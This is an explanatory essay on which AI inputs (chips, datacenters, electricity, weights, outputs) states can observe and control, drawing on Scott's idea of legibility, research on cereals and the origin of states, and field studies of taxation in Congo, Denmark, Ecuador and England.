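# Which AI inputs states can monitor and control: chips, datacenters, energy, weights and outputs

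## What legibility means and what goes into making AI

A government that wants to tax artificial intelligence (AI), regulate it or keep it from a rival has to find out which parts of the industry its officials can observe. Earlier states had a similar problem with farming. A tax collector could count the sacks of grain in a village's barns after the harvest, and some scholars connect the rise of the first states to crops that allowed this. It is less obvious what an AI regulator can count. The candidates include computer chips, the datacenters that house them, the electricity the datacenters use, the calculations that produce an AI model, the file that holds the finished model, and the text or pictures the model produces.

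Legibility is how easily a state can see, identify and measure something from the outside. The political scientist James C. Scott popularized the term in the study of government with *Seeing Like a State* (1998). He described the premodern state as "partially blind" because its officials knew very little about their subjects' land, harvests, whereabouts or even identity, and had no common measure for comparing what they did know. Scott applies the term both to this condition and to states' long effort to change it through censuses, land maps, standard weights and registers. That effort increased state capacity, which is a state's practical ability to collect revenue, gather information and enforce its rules.

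Surnames are one of his examples. In November 1849 the Spanish governor of the Philippines, Narciso Clavería, ordered Filipinos to take permanent Hispanic surnames. Most had only a baptismal name from a short list of saints, so tax officials could not tell them apart. Local officials received pages from an alphabetical catalogue and handed out the names on them, so in some towns every surname began with the same letter. The government expected the new register of taxpayers to cost up to 20,000 pesos and to bring in 100,000 or 200,000 pesos a year. Some officials sent in incomplete returns or none, and because the registers rarely included people's earlier names, the administration could no longer trace property and tax payments from before 1849. By the twentieth century, however, the vast majority of Filipinos had these surnames.

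Legibility in this sense always depends on who is looking. Before the decree, neighbours in a Philippine town easily recognised each other, but the administrator and the tax collector could not easily tell people apart. A company that rents out computers knows its customers' names and bills, while a ministry in the same city may know neither. Scott also describes how officials produce the facts they work with. They choose a common unit, sort and count cases in that unit, and add them up. The total is useful to someone at the centre, but it hides any differences between cases that the unit leaves out. Both points apply to the units now used to measure AI.

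### Existence, use and control

A state may want to know that a thing exists, to know what people use it for, or to be able to withhold it from them. Achieving one of these does not guarantee the others. For example, an official who finds a full granary knows that the grain exists, but can learn only by asking or watching whether the owner means to eat it, sow it, sell it or feed an army with it. The official can also padlock the granary without learning what the grain is for.

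The same gaps appear in AI. A passer-by can see a large computing facility from the road without learning anything about the calculations inside. A ministry can read a published research paper and understand what it is for, but cannot withdraw it from other readers. Economists call a good excludable if a supplier or state can deny it to particular users. The US rules of October 2022 that prohibited the sale of certain AI chips to Chinese organisations relied on chips being excludable, and applied regardless of what a buyer intended to do with them.

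In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues use "visibility" to cover both knowledge of existence and knowledge of use. They distinguish it from allocation (shifting resources among users) and enforcement (responding to breaches of a rule). Separating existence from use is practical because different people hold the evidence for each. The operator of a computing facility can normally see how many chips a customer is using, of what type, at what hours, and with how much internet traffic, and can make a reasonable guess at the kind of work. Machines that answer questions from the public need constant traffic, whereas machines that are building a new model typically read data from storage on the same site. The operator would still not know what the new model was for.

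### The production chain

AI production starts with the design of a chip and ends with the output on a user's screen. Data, algorithms and skilled people are also inputs.

| Item | What kind of thing it is | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Information | The design company |
| Chips | Physical objects | Mostly large technology and cloud companies |
| Datacenter | Physical object | A technology company, a cloud company or a landlord |
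| Electricity | Flow | Power companies and grid operators, up to the datacenter's meter |
| Training run | Flow of calculations | The AI developer, on its own or rented chips |
| Weights | Information | The developer, or anyone with a copy |
| Inference | Flow of calculations | Whoever runs the model |
| Outputs | Information | The user, and often the company that runs the model |
| Data | Information | Publishers, websites, data suppliers and developers |
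| Algorithms | Information | Researchers and companies, and the public once someone publishes them |
| Skilled people | Neither object, flow nor information | Nobody; employers have only their contracts |

**Chips.** Most AI work runs on graphics processing units (GPUs) or similar chips, which perform many calculations at the same time. Nvidia, the largest seller, designs its chips and leaves the manufacturing to others. Google involves a second company, Broadcom, in designing its chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs). According to Epoch AI, a research group that compiles data on the industry, Google draws up the general architecture, while Broadcom handles the physical design and places the orders with the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. TSMC prints the circuits onto thin discs of silicon, and for the most advanced chips it needs machines that use extreme ultraviolet light. Only the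 Dutch firm ASML makes these machines, according to the *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a guide for the US Congress from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC). Other firms then often build the chips into servers, so a chip's first buyer may not be the company that runs it.

In the AI industry, "compute" means the computing power used to train or run AI models. Its smallest unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic operation such as one multiplication. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, while the total computation used for a task is measured in FLOP.

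Because chips differ greatly in speed, analysts convert chip counts into H100-equivalents, named after the H100, a chip that Nvidia launched in late 2022. Epoch AI takes the highest number of 8-bit operations (calculations on short, low-precision numbers) that a chip can perform each second, divides it by the H100's figure, and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so one million of them amount to 2.3 million H100-equivalents. For chips that cannot handle 8-bit numbers, Epoch AI compares 16-bit speeds instead. Analysts can use the unit to add different chips into a world total, which Epoch AI put at around 20 million H100-equivalents in the spring of 2026. The unit is a simplification of the sort Scott describes, since it measures theoretical peak speed and leaves out memory, the connections between chips, and the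 hours that a chip stands idle.

**Datacenters.** A datacenter is a building or group of buildings that holds thousands of chips, along with servers, network cables and cooling equipment. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. But ownership is a poor guide to who uses the compute. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from cloud companies, which sell computing time over the internet. Google owns its chips but divides them among its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, its other products and its paying customers, and it does not publish the shares. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) therefore gives only a wide range for Google DeepMind's compute at the end of 2025, from about 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents.

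**Electricity.** Chips turn electric power into calculations and heat. Engineers measure a large datacenter's power draw in megawatts or gigawatts (GW, billions of watts). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* calculated that the AI chips in its records would draw over 10 GW, around twice the average consumption of New York City. A whole datacenter draws roughly double what its chips do, because the servers, the network and the building's own systems also need power.

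The amount of computation that a given amount of power supports also changes over time. OpenAI has disclosed that its computing capacity grew a little more than ninefold, from about 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute, measured in H100-equivalents, grew about seventeenfold over the same two years. An official who knew only the electricity figures would therefore have underestimated the growth in compute by almost half. Most of the difference presumably comes from newer chips, which perform more operations per watt.

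### Training and weights

A training run is the computation that produces a model from data. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the method behind nearly all current systems. The model is a network of many simple processing units in layers, and each connection between two units has a numerical strength. To train a language model, software first cuts a passage of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model predicts the next token, the software compares the prediction with the actual next token, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the connection strengths to reduce the error. This cycle repeats over billions or trillions of examples.

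The first and longest stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. It produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but gives unpolished answers. In the second stage, post-training, developers refine the base model with selected examples and with rewards for good answers. This stage usually needs less compute and more human labour. Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute when models are used.

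The size of a training run follows from a short multiplication:

total FLOP = number of chips × FLOP per second of each chip at full speed × seconds of running time × fraction of full speed that the chips achieve

Heim and colleagues give fewer than 10²³ operations for AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, and about a hundred times more for models like GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. That is around 10²⁵, a one followed by 25 zeros. A developer with 10,000 chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, could complete 10²⁵ operations in a million seconds, or just under twelve days, if the chips ran at full speed. Real chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another, and at 40 percent of full speed the same run would take 29 days. A developer can therefore reach a given total with many chips in a short time or with fewer chips over a longer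 one.

Training produces a set of connection strengths, which are numbers called the model's weights. They are stored in a computer file, and anyone who has the file can run the model on suitable hardware without repeating the training. Some developers keep the file on their own or rented servers and let customers reach the model only through a website or a software connection. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. The weights are only part of a product such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software.

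### Inference and outputs

Inference means running a finished model to produce outputs. Every question to a chatbot triggers new calculations with the stored weights, which normally do not change as a result. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute of a training run, but a popular service handles an enormous number of requests. So-called reasoning systems use more compute per answer because they write out intermediate steps first.

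Estimates of how compute divides between training and inference depend on whose compute one counts. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) states that inference, including uses such as internet search, voice recognition and translation, already took up most AI compute. Epoch AI found that OpenAI used about half its compute in 2025 for inference and half for research and training. These figures are compatible because the first covers the whole economy and the second covers a single company that builds new models. In 2024, according to Epoch AI, most of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments, and a smaller part went to the final training runs of models it released. Nobody could therefore work out the size of OpenAI's largest training run from the number of chips it rents.

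Outputs are the text, images, video and computer code that a model produces or, in the case of AI agents, a series of actions on a computer. Companies count text outputs in tokens and often charge by the token. Outputs can also serve as training data. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate a stronger "teacher" model by training it on the teacher's answers. Distillation is common within companies, but Anthropic and OpenAI have accused Chinese competitors of using fraudulent accounts to distill their models without permission.

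### Data, algorithms and people

Much of the training data for language models comes from the public internet. Before training, workers and software collect the material, remove duplicates and harmful content, and put the rest into a standard format. Some data needs labels that only a person can supply, such as which X-ray images show a tumour. Developers increasingly add synthetic data, generated by other models or simulations.

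Algorithms here are the methods developers use to design and train a model. Most leading systems use a network design called the transformer, whose "attention" mechanism helps the model pick out the parts of a text that matter most for interpreting the rest. The transformer is public knowledge, but other methods exist only in a company's internal code or in the memory of the engineers who worked them out. Better algorithms also reduce the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability, so the same hardware figures can correspond to a more capable model.

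The people who make AI include researchers, chip designers and the large, much less visible workforce that labels data. They can take what they know to another employer or country, but where they choose to work depends partly on access to computing hardware. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* gives the gap in computing resources between companies and universities as one reason many computer science professors have taken full-time or part-time jobs in industry.

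## Grain and the first states: the historical statistics

As far as historians know, every large preindustrial agricultural state relied on cereals such as wheat, barley, rice, millet or maize. Farmers in New Guinea, the Amazon basin and parts of tropical Africa grew roots and tubers instead, often with high yields, but they seldom had any political authority above a chief. Scholars disagree about whether cereals mattered because of how much food they supplied or because rulers could easily take it.

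The older explanation of the first states is that farming produced more food than hunting and gathering, so farmers had a surplus beyond what they needed to survive. The surplus fed people who grew no food, such as soldiers, craftsmen and officials. A ruling class formed, and states followed. This explanation goes back to Adam Smith and earlier writers, and Friedrich Engels and Jared Diamond gave versions of it. If it is right, a region's political history depends largely on how productive its land is.

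The economists Mayshar, Moav and Pascali (2021) reject the surplus theory in *The Origin of the State* (*Journal of Political Economy*, April 2022). They think the decisive property of a crop is its appropriability, meaning how easily someone other than the producer can take or tax it. They note that hunter-gatherers also improved their techniques over thousands of years, but the extra food apparently supported larger populations instead of creating a lasting surplus. The change to farming took several millennia, slow enough for population growth to absorb those gains too.

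They also argue that a ruler can tax people who have no surplus. If a collector starts taking a tenth of each harvest from a village of 100 people whose barley just feeds them, some villagers starve or leave. Those who remain have more land each and harvest more per head. The village might settle at 81 people who grow 90 rations, eat 81 and hand over nine. A visitor would then see a surplus that the tax had created.

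### What a collector can take

James C. Scott had made a similar argument about crops in *Against the Grain* (2017). Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019), a blog essay on the book, quotes his description of cereals as "visible, divisible, assessable, storable, transportable, and 'rationable'". Scott asks why history has no lentil, cassava or potato states, although several of these crops give more calories per unit of land than wheat and barley.

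Cereals grow above ground, and a whole field ripens at about the same time. Farmers have to harvest it promptly, so an official knows when to come. Before the harvest, the official can classify the field by its soil, look up the usual yield, and cut a sample patch to adjust the estimate for that year. Afterwards the farmer must store the grain, because it has to last until the next harvest. The grains are small and regular, so anyone with a standard basket can measure them and divide them into rations. They also keep for a long time and carry a lot of energy for their weight, so they are worth moving to a distant granary.

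Legumes such as lentils and chickpeas also grow in plain sight and dry well. But according to Slate Star Codex, the plants do not ripen all at once, so a farmer can tell the tax collector that more will be ready next week.

Roots and tubers are much harder to tax. Cassava ripens in about a year and can then stay in the ground for another year or two, so farmers can dig it up whenever their families need it. Once dug up, it starts to rot within two or three days in African temperatures. Roots and tubers are also about 70 percent water by weight.

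Suppose a ruler claims a tenth of each farm's food. The collector visits a barley farmer just after threshing, finds the year's crop in one store, and loads every tenth basket onto a donkey. Soldiers can eat that barley the following winter. A cassava farmer digs up three days' food at a time, so less than one percent of a year's supply is above ground when the collector arrives. To get a tenth, the collector would have to dig up more than five weeks' worth of roots and deliver them to people who could eat them within days. The collector also couldn't easily check how many roots were left in the field.

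Armies also had difficulty seizing crops left in the ground. Mayshar and colleagues cite the historian William McNeill on villagers along the Spanish army's route during the sixteenth-century Dutch wars. The villagers found that if they left their potatoes in the ground, the crop survived even ruthless requisitioning, because foraging parties did not want to dig while there was grain in the barns.

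### The farmer's choice

Farmers who know all this may choose their crops accordingly. Mayshar and colleagues build a mathematical model of that choice. A plot yields 1 unit of food if the farmer plants only cereals, and 1 − d if the farmer plants only tubers, so d is the productivity advantage of cereals. Bandits or tax collectors take a share t of the cereals and none of the tubers. A farmer who plants a share c of the land with cereals keeps

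food kept = c(1 − t) + (1 − c)(1 − d) = (1 − d) + c(d − t)

Growing more cereals makes the farmer better off only if the gain in yield (d) is larger than the loss to takers (t).

For example, a farm might be able to grow 100 baskets of barley or 80 baskets of cassava. If a ruler demands 15 baskets of barley, the farmer keeps 85 and goes on growing barley. If the ruler demands 30, barley would leave the farmer only 70, so the farmer plants cassava and the ruler gets nothing. The ruler can collect at most about 20 baskets. A thousand such farms could pay for a guard that costs 10,000 baskets a year, with some left over for the collectors' wages and the palace.

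In a more fertile valley, a farm can grow 200 baskets of barley or 196 of cassava. A tax of more than four baskets makes the farmer switch to cassava. A thousand farms therefore yield at most 4,000 baskets in tax, which is too little to pay the guard. The richer valley has no state, because in the model a state depends on the gap between the two crops' yields.

In the model, bandits steal cereals when there is no state, and their number grows until another bandit would earn no more from theft than from foraging. A ruler who keeps bandits out can promise a tax rate lower than the share they would steal, so farmers never do worse under a state than without one, even though the ruler is selfish. This result assumes that the ruler protects farmers completely and keeps to the promised tax rate, but many early kings may have done neither.

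### Pre-industrial societies

Mayshar and colleagues first tested the theory on the *Ethnographic Atlas* (1967), the anthropologist George Murdock's compilation of data on 1,267 societies. Most of the descriptions date from the nineteenth century and the first half of the twentieth. The atlas places each society on one of five levels, from no authority above the local community, through small and larger chiefdoms, to states and large states. Societies that mainly grew cereals ranked about 0.7 of a level higher than the others.

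That comparison does not show which came first. Officials in Mesopotamia ordered farmers to plough and harrow repeatedly to raise grain yields, and a ruler who wanted taxable crops could have pushed farmers into growing them. The economists therefore used climate, which influences the choice of crop but which no ruler can change. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) estimates what each crop would yield in every part of the world if farmers relied only on rain and used simple methods. For each society, the economists took the best cereal's calories per hectare and subtracted those of the best root or tuber.

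When climate increases the advantage of cereals by one standard deviation (a typical difference between societies), the probability that a society mainly grows cereals rises by 21 percentage points, and hierarchy rises by about a quarter of a level. Dividing the rise in hierarchy by the rise in cereal growing gives an effect of 1.17 levels for a society that takes up cereals, slightly more than the step from a large chiefdom to a state. Other versions of the calculation, which allow for differences between continents and for many features of geography, give effects of roughly 0.8 to 1.1 levels.

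Productive land is also associated with more hierarchy when considered alone, but its effect is close to zero (−0.04 of a level) once the calculation includes cereals. This is the main evidence against the surplus theory.

Only 56 societies had data on taxes. Among them, growing cereals raised the tax burden by about one point on a scale from zero to two, which bears directly on the proposed mechanism.

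The method works only if climate affects hierarchy through the choice of crop alone. Tropical diseases could violate this condition, since they are common where people grow tubers and may also have weakened governments. The yield estimates may also be wrong. In the FAO's climate-based estimates, cereals produce more calories than roots and tubers on about 99 percent of the land, but in its harvest statistics for 1961, cassava in sub-Saharan Africa yielded 9.1 million kilocalories per hectare and maize 3.7 million. If the climate-based estimates understate tuber yields in the tropics, some farmers who seem to have accepted less food to keep it from being taken were planting the crop that yielded more.

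### Ancient states and new crops

The atlas describes societies that lived thousands of years after the first farmers. For an earlier period, Mayshar and colleagues used an index of government in AD 450 for the territories of 151 modern countries. A territory scores 0 if it had no authority above the tribe, 0.75 if it had a chiefdom and 1 if it had a fuller government. Instead of modern yields, they used data on where the wild relatives of crops were found, since people could domesticate a plant only where its ancestor grew.

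Territories with wild relatives of cereals, but none of roots or tubers, scored about 0.5 higher than territories with neither, a large difference given the average score of 0.38. Territories with both kinds of plant did not score significantly higher than those with neither. The surplus theory does not easily explain this second result, because a wider choice of crops should have meant more food. The result makes sense if farmers who had the choice preferred crops that were harder to take.

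An unmeasured difference between places could always explain the result of comparing them, so the economists looked at what happened when the crops changed. Before 1500, maize was the only major cereal in the Americas, which also had cassava, potatoes and sweet potatoes. The Old World had the other main cereals, and yams were its only major root crop. After Columbus, ships carried crops in both directions, and the advantage of cereals over tubers shifted by different amounts in different territories. A one-standard-deviation rise in that advantage increased the government index by 0.19. Changes in land productivity had no significant effect.

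Most of the effect appeared in the sixteenth century, although farmers in Europe and Africa generally did not take up the American crops until the seventeenth. European conquest was also transforming governments at the same time. When the economists left out colonies and protectorates, the effect shrank by about a third but remained statistically significant.

They found a similar pattern in archaeological data. They divided the land into squares of one degree of latitude by one of longitude and checked which had a city by AD 400. Of the squares where cereals were the only crops with wild relatives, 21 percent had a city, compared with 1.3 percent of the rest. Within individual modern countries, the gap was about half as large. After farming arrived, the probability of finding a site rose by 14 percentage points more in the cereal-only squares than in squares without wild relatives of any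 crop. Squares with wild roots or tubers showed no such additional rise. However, a settlement is not necessarily a state, and buildings may have survived better in dry cereal regions than in wet tropical ones.

New Guinea offers more direct evidence of a productive tuber's effects. The sweet potato arrived there in the seventeenth century and quickly became the staple. Food production and population grew substantially, and people slaughtered more pigs at communal festivals. But the highlands remained politically fragmented, with frequent wars between tribes.

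### The replication

Cook, Duprey and colleagues (2023), in a replication also titled *The Origin of the State*, reran the calculations based on the *Ethnographic Atlas* with the original data and code and got almost the same figures. They then changed some of the choices behind the calculations to see how much the result depended on them. The table gives their estimates for the version that includes both cereals and land productivity. The p-value is the probability of an estimate at least this far from zero if cereals had no effect.

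| Version of the calculation | Effect of cereals, in levels of hierarchy | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Original choices | 1.06 | 0.06 |
| Cap on the highest 3 percent of cereal advantages | 0.63 | 0.15 |
| Only societies that mainly grew cereals, roots or tubers | 1.26 | 0.10 |
| Wider sample of 1,059 societies | 1.18 | 0.03 |
| Allowance for five climate zones | 0.42 | 0.58 |

The result is slightly firmer with the wider sample than in the original. With growers only, the estimate stays large but becomes less certain. The cap and the climate zones weaken the result more because they lower the estimate itself. When Cook and colleagues kept the climate zones and let a statistical procedure choose the other controls, the effect of cereals vanished (−0.04), while land productivity had a weakly significant positive effect.

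Part of the difficulty is that good land for cereals is usually good land in general. Across the societies in the atlas, the correlation between the advantage of cereals and land productivity is just under 0.8, where 1 would mean they always move together. Few societies had fertile land on which cereals offered little advantage, so the comparison depends heavily on those few. Controlling for climate zones makes this worse, because the differences that the method needs also come from climate. The last row of the table may therefore reflect a lack of information as much as the absence of an effect.

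Cook and colleagues also found that among societies whose main crop was a cereal, root or tuber, those that got more of their food from farming had more complex hierarchies, whichever crop they grew. This contradicts the original finding that farming made no difference without cereals. Cook and colleagues did not test the data on AD 450, the exchange of crops after Columbus or the archaeological sites. The *Journal of Political Economy* accepted a comment on the original article in 2025.

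Several kinds of data support the claim that cereals encouraged hierarchy, but the size of the effect in the atlas is uncertain. The claim that land productivity had no effect of its own is weaker, because it rests on finding no effect in data where the influences of cereals and productivity are hard to separate.

### The four-thousand-year gap

Grain may have made states possible, but the first lasting states appeared about four thousand years after people domesticated the main cereals, according to a review of *Against the Grain* in the magazine *Inference*. People in Mesopotamia lived in permanent settlements by 6000 BC, long before Uruk, the first true city-state in Scott's account, arose around 3300 BC.

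Scott answers that early farmers had other things to eat. The first towns mostly stood near wetlands with fish, game and wild plants, and people who could live on these had little reason to put up with taxes. Between 3500 and 2500 BC the sea level fell, and the rivers probably carried less water. People crowded into places that still had enough, where they depended on irrigated grain. In the terms of the economists' model, drought increased grain's advantage over other foods.

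Mayshar and colleagues add that some hierarchy developed long before states did. Archaeologists have found a communal storage pit from about 9000 BC in the Jordan Valley, and someone presumably had to organise building it and sharing the food. Differences in house sizes and grave contents from that period also suggest inherited inequality.

These replies are plausible, but they change the theory by making grain one condition among several, alongside a lack of other food and of places to escape to. The anthropologist Robert Carneiro had already proposed in 1970 that states formed where mountains, desert or sea stopped defeated people from leaving. Dry river valleys often had both taxable grain and natural barriers, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

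### The potatoes of the Andes

The Incas built a powerful state in the Andes, where people freeze-dried potatoes for storage. This gave a tuber one of the main properties that the theory reserves for cereals. Mayshar and colleagues reply that the Incas also grew maize, but concede that it is "too simplistic" to class only cereals as appropriable. Spanish colonists later collected potatoes as tribute and used them to feed workers in their silver mines.

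The potato thus fits a theory about appropriability, though not one about plant families. It grows in cool climates, has a harvest season and keeps fairly well, so a tax collector can treat it much like grain. Cassava has none of these advantages. Still, when researchers group potatoes with cereals, critics can reasonably ask whether the grouping reflects the crop's properties or the state that grew up around it. Researchers could test the theory better by scoring every crop for storage life, harvest season and weight before looking at the political outcome.

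Similar questions arise over three societies that the atlas lists as large states reliant on roots or tubers. One was a Chinese village that grew many sweet potatoes, but China's government had long relied on grain taxes. Belarus grew potatoes, but neighbouring powers ruled it for most of its history. The Bubi, on an island off Cameroon, grew yams and for a time had a king, though his realm was closer to a loose alliance of chiefdoms. These explanations are reasonable, but nobody has examined the atlas's many cereal-growing states as sceptically.

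### Archaeology and the meaning of "state"

Archaeologists disagree about what started these changes. T. Douglas Price and Ofer Bar-Yosef defended the surplus theory in 2010, arguing that farming supported a stable economy from which an elite emerged. Jacques Cauvin argued that religious changes came before the change to farming. Both accounts predate *Against the Grain* but conflict with Scott's emphasis on the tax collector. Evidence that grain stores and inequality appeared together cannot show which account is right, because a store may hold a surplus, an ordinary year's food or supplies for a ritual feast.

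One reader of the Slate Star Codex review objected that the Egyptian state collected much of its tax as labour on its own fields, unlike Scott's collector, who goes from farm to farm. Another replied that those fields still produced grain, and that officials still had to judge how much a field should yield. The reviewer was only partly convinced by Scott and thought grain's high calorie yield deserved more attention as a rival explanation.

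The anthropologist Alain Testart, who had linked food storage to social inequality in 1982, raised a more basic objection to theories of this type in *Comment on R. L. Carneiro's Article on the Origin of the State* (Testart, 2012). He wrote that environmental explanations neglect the question of what a state is. He started from Max Weber's definition, under which a state has the legal monopoly of violence. He was criticising Carneiro, but the objection also applies to the statistics on grain. The atlas counts levels of authority, and the archaeological data record cities, temples and palaces. A society could have all of these while several armed groups competed for control.

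### Easy taxation and good government

Mayshar and colleagues acknowledge that their statistics do not show how cereals led to hierarchy. Confiscation is one possibility. Large communal stores may also have needed managers, and a crop that is easy to transport encourages trade, which benefits from laws and roads. Stored grain attracts raiders, so farmers may have wanted protection. Several of these could have happened together, and only some involve officials who could see and measure the harvest.

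The results are also averages. The presence or absence of wild cereals, roots and tubers accounts for only about a third of the differences between territories in AD 450.

None of the data sets measures how well rulers governed. In the economists' model, a state leaves farmers at least as well off as they were among bandits. Scott describes early subjects as malnourished, overworked and inclined to run away, and suggests that city walls served partly to keep them in. The statistics fit both descriptions. They support the view that appropriable crops helped states to form, but give no reason to assume that a government that can see and seize a good, whether barley or computer chips, will manage it wisely. Even with taxable grain, early states often collapsed. The Third Dynasty of Ur in Mesopotamia lasted about a hundred years under five kings, and the archaeologist Robert Adams found that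 degree of stability astonishing.

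## Hidden goods and outside reports: field studies of taxation

When farmers grow a crop that is hard to take, tax collectors can tax something nearby that people cannot hide, get their figures from someone other than the taxpayer, or settle for a rough sign of wealth, as English officials did when they counted windows. The statistics on cereals and tubers leave out these responses, as if the ruler simply got nothing. Economists have studied all three in places where records or witnesses survive.

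### Coltan and gold in eastern Congo

Since the 1990s the government of the Democratic Republic of the Congo has lost direct control of large parts of the country's east, and armed groups have taken over some of the government's functions. One group, the NDC-R, controlled 108 villages in September 2017 and taxed 38,480 adults. It took a census in each village, collected a monthly poll tax and issued mining permits. Economists call such a group a "stationary bandit". It keeps rivals out of a territory and regularly taxes the people there, which gives it a reason to protect what they produce.

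*On the Origins of the State* (Sánchez de la Sierra 2018, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2020) studies where these groups settle and what they tax. It compares coltan and gold, which people in the region dig by hand. Coltan, an ore used in electronics, is bulky. A miner produces about 20 kilograms a day, and porters carry it to the nearest village in sacks of up to 75 kilograms. A day of gold mining yields at most ten grams, which miners can hide in their clothes or swallow.

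The prices of coltan and gold both rose sharply for reasons that had little to do with Congolese armed groups. In 2000 Sony announced the PlayStation 2, which used coltan, and speculation by processing firms drove the price of a kilogram from $90 to $590. The price had collapsed by the end of the year. Gold rose after 2006 as investors looked for a safe asset, and by 2012 it cost up to six times as much as before.

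Nobody had kept records of what the armed groups did, so ten surveyors reconstructed the history from villagers' memories. They spent a week in each of 239 villages, with a total of 411 mines. In each village they trained local "history specialists" to compile a yearly account going back to 1995, interviewed six to eight households separately, and then compared the accounts in a day-long meeting.

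The table shows how much more likely each activity became in places with the mineral, relative to places without it, when the world price rose. The figures are for a rise to about 2.7 times the original price, because the calculation uses the logarithm of the price.

| Activity of an armed group | Coltan, percentage points | Gold, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Taxing minerals as they left the mine | +6 | −4 (not significant) |
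| Charging miners a fee to enter | +1 (not significant) | +4 (weakly significant) |
| Holding sole armed control of the mine | +7 | +5 (not significant) |
| Providing security at the mine | +6 | +5 (not significant) |
| Holding sole armed control of the village | +4 (not significant) | +12 |
| Providing security in the village | +2 (not significant) | +15 |

Armed groups at the coltan mines put a barrier across the road, inspected the porters' loads and took a share. The effect was concentrated at mines near an airstrip, because the roads are poor and coltan leaves the region by plane. The same barrier would have caught very little at a gold mine, so the groups sold work permits to gold miners instead. They also settled in the villages where the miners' families lived and spent the money, on average ten hours' walk from the mines. A higher gold price also made a group 7 percentage points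 more likely to tax the village food market and 7 points more likely to run a tax administration there. A higher coltan price made a village tax administration 5 points less likely, presumably because the barrier at the mine brought in more money for less work.

The groups could not see the gold, so they taxed activities they could see, such as people entering a mine or selling food.

Part of the contrast between the minerals may come from differences between the armed groups involved. Militias and groups with foreign ties responded to the coltan boom. By the time the gold price rose, members of the Congolese army were running many of the protection rackets, and the gold results weaken when Sánchez de la Sierra leaves out the army. The findings on village tax administrations are more robust, and they grow stronger when the calculation compares each armed organisation only with itself. Villagers'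 memories are another weak point. Some recalled local gold prices above the world price, so the main calculations use US prices.

Coltan's visibility also attracted fighting. The share of coltan areas that suffered an attack rose by 65 percentage points in 2000, compared with 25 points in gold areas. Villagers gained from having a stationary bandit when it was a militia or members of the army. An index based on cattle purchases, weddings and new arrivals rose by about a quarter to a third of a standard deviation under these groups, but did not rise under groups from outside the area. *On the Ends of the State*, a follow-up study by Sánchez de la Sierra, Henn and colleagues, examined villages where an international military operation permanently ended the groups' ability to collect regular taxes. The groups that had taxed and protected these villages then plundered them.

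### Employers and banks as witnesses

Modern tax offices depend largely on third-party reporting and rarely observe work or purchases directly. In third-party reporting, someone other than the regulated person or firm gives information to the state. For example, employers report wages and banks report interest, and the tax office compares these reports with the taxpayer's own return.

Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, tested how much this matters with the help of the Danish tax authorities. They selected a representative sample of more than 40,000 income tax filers. Auditors thoroughly checked the returns of a random half and deliberately left the rest alone. The following year, the tax authorities sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

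The audits found almost no evasion on income reported by third parties such as employers and banks, but substantial evasion on self-reported income. Overall evasion was modest because third parties reported most Danish income. Earlier audits and threatening letters both led people to declare more self-reported income, but neither changed how much third-party-reported income they declared.

The experiment randomised the audits and letters, but not third-party reporting. Wage earners and business owners may differ in honesty or in their opportunities to cheat, so the gap in evasion does not by itself prove that outside reports caused it. The response to the letters makes the case for outside reports more convincing. If wage earners had been hiding wages and hoping to escape an audit, the threat of one should have made them declare more, but it did not.

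US figures show a similar gap. Johnson writes in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*, an article for the Tax Policy Center, that Americans report wages with 99 percent accuracy but misreport about 55 percent of income with little or no outside reporting, such as some farm, rental and small-business income. Employers also withhold tax from wages, so the 99 percent reflects both withholding and outside reporting. The IRS, the US tax agency, finds that compliance is higher with outside reports and higher again with withholding. The estimates rest partly on audits, which miss some evasion.

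An employer and its workers could agree to report low wages and share the tax they save. *Why can modern governments tax so much?* (Kleven, Kreiner and Saez, 2016) uses a mathematical model to explain why such agreements fail in large firms. A firm with many employees needs accurate records to run its business, and any one employee can reveal them. If each employee had a 1 percent chance of doing so in a given year, a firm with five employees would face a risk of about 5 percent, while a firm with 500 would almost certainly be exposed. On this account, governments could tax more as economies developed partly because more people came to work for large firms.

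Outside reports help only with the items they cover. Ecuador's tax authority wrote to firms whose declared revenue was lower than other sources indicated. In *Dodging the Taxman*, Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017) found that most of the firms did not respond. Those that responded raised their declared revenue, and matched the authority's figure when the letter gave one. But they also raised their declared costs by 96 cents for every extra dollar of revenue, so their taxable profit increased by only four cents. The authority had good information about sales but could not easily check costs.

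Reports from employers and banks can therefore replace direct observation if the reporter has accurate records and cannot easily collude with the taxpayer. They work less well when the taxpayer can adjust another figure that nobody else reports, or when the authority does not follow up.

### The English window tax

Eighteenth-century governments had no payroll reports to consult. From 1662, England had tried to judge a household's wealth by its fireplaces, charging two shillings for each hearth and stove. Collectors had to go inside to count them, which people bitterly resented. In 1696 William III introduced a tax on windows, which officials could count from the street. Parliament intended the number of windows as a proxy, or easily measured substitute, for the value of the house and so for the occupant's ability to pay.

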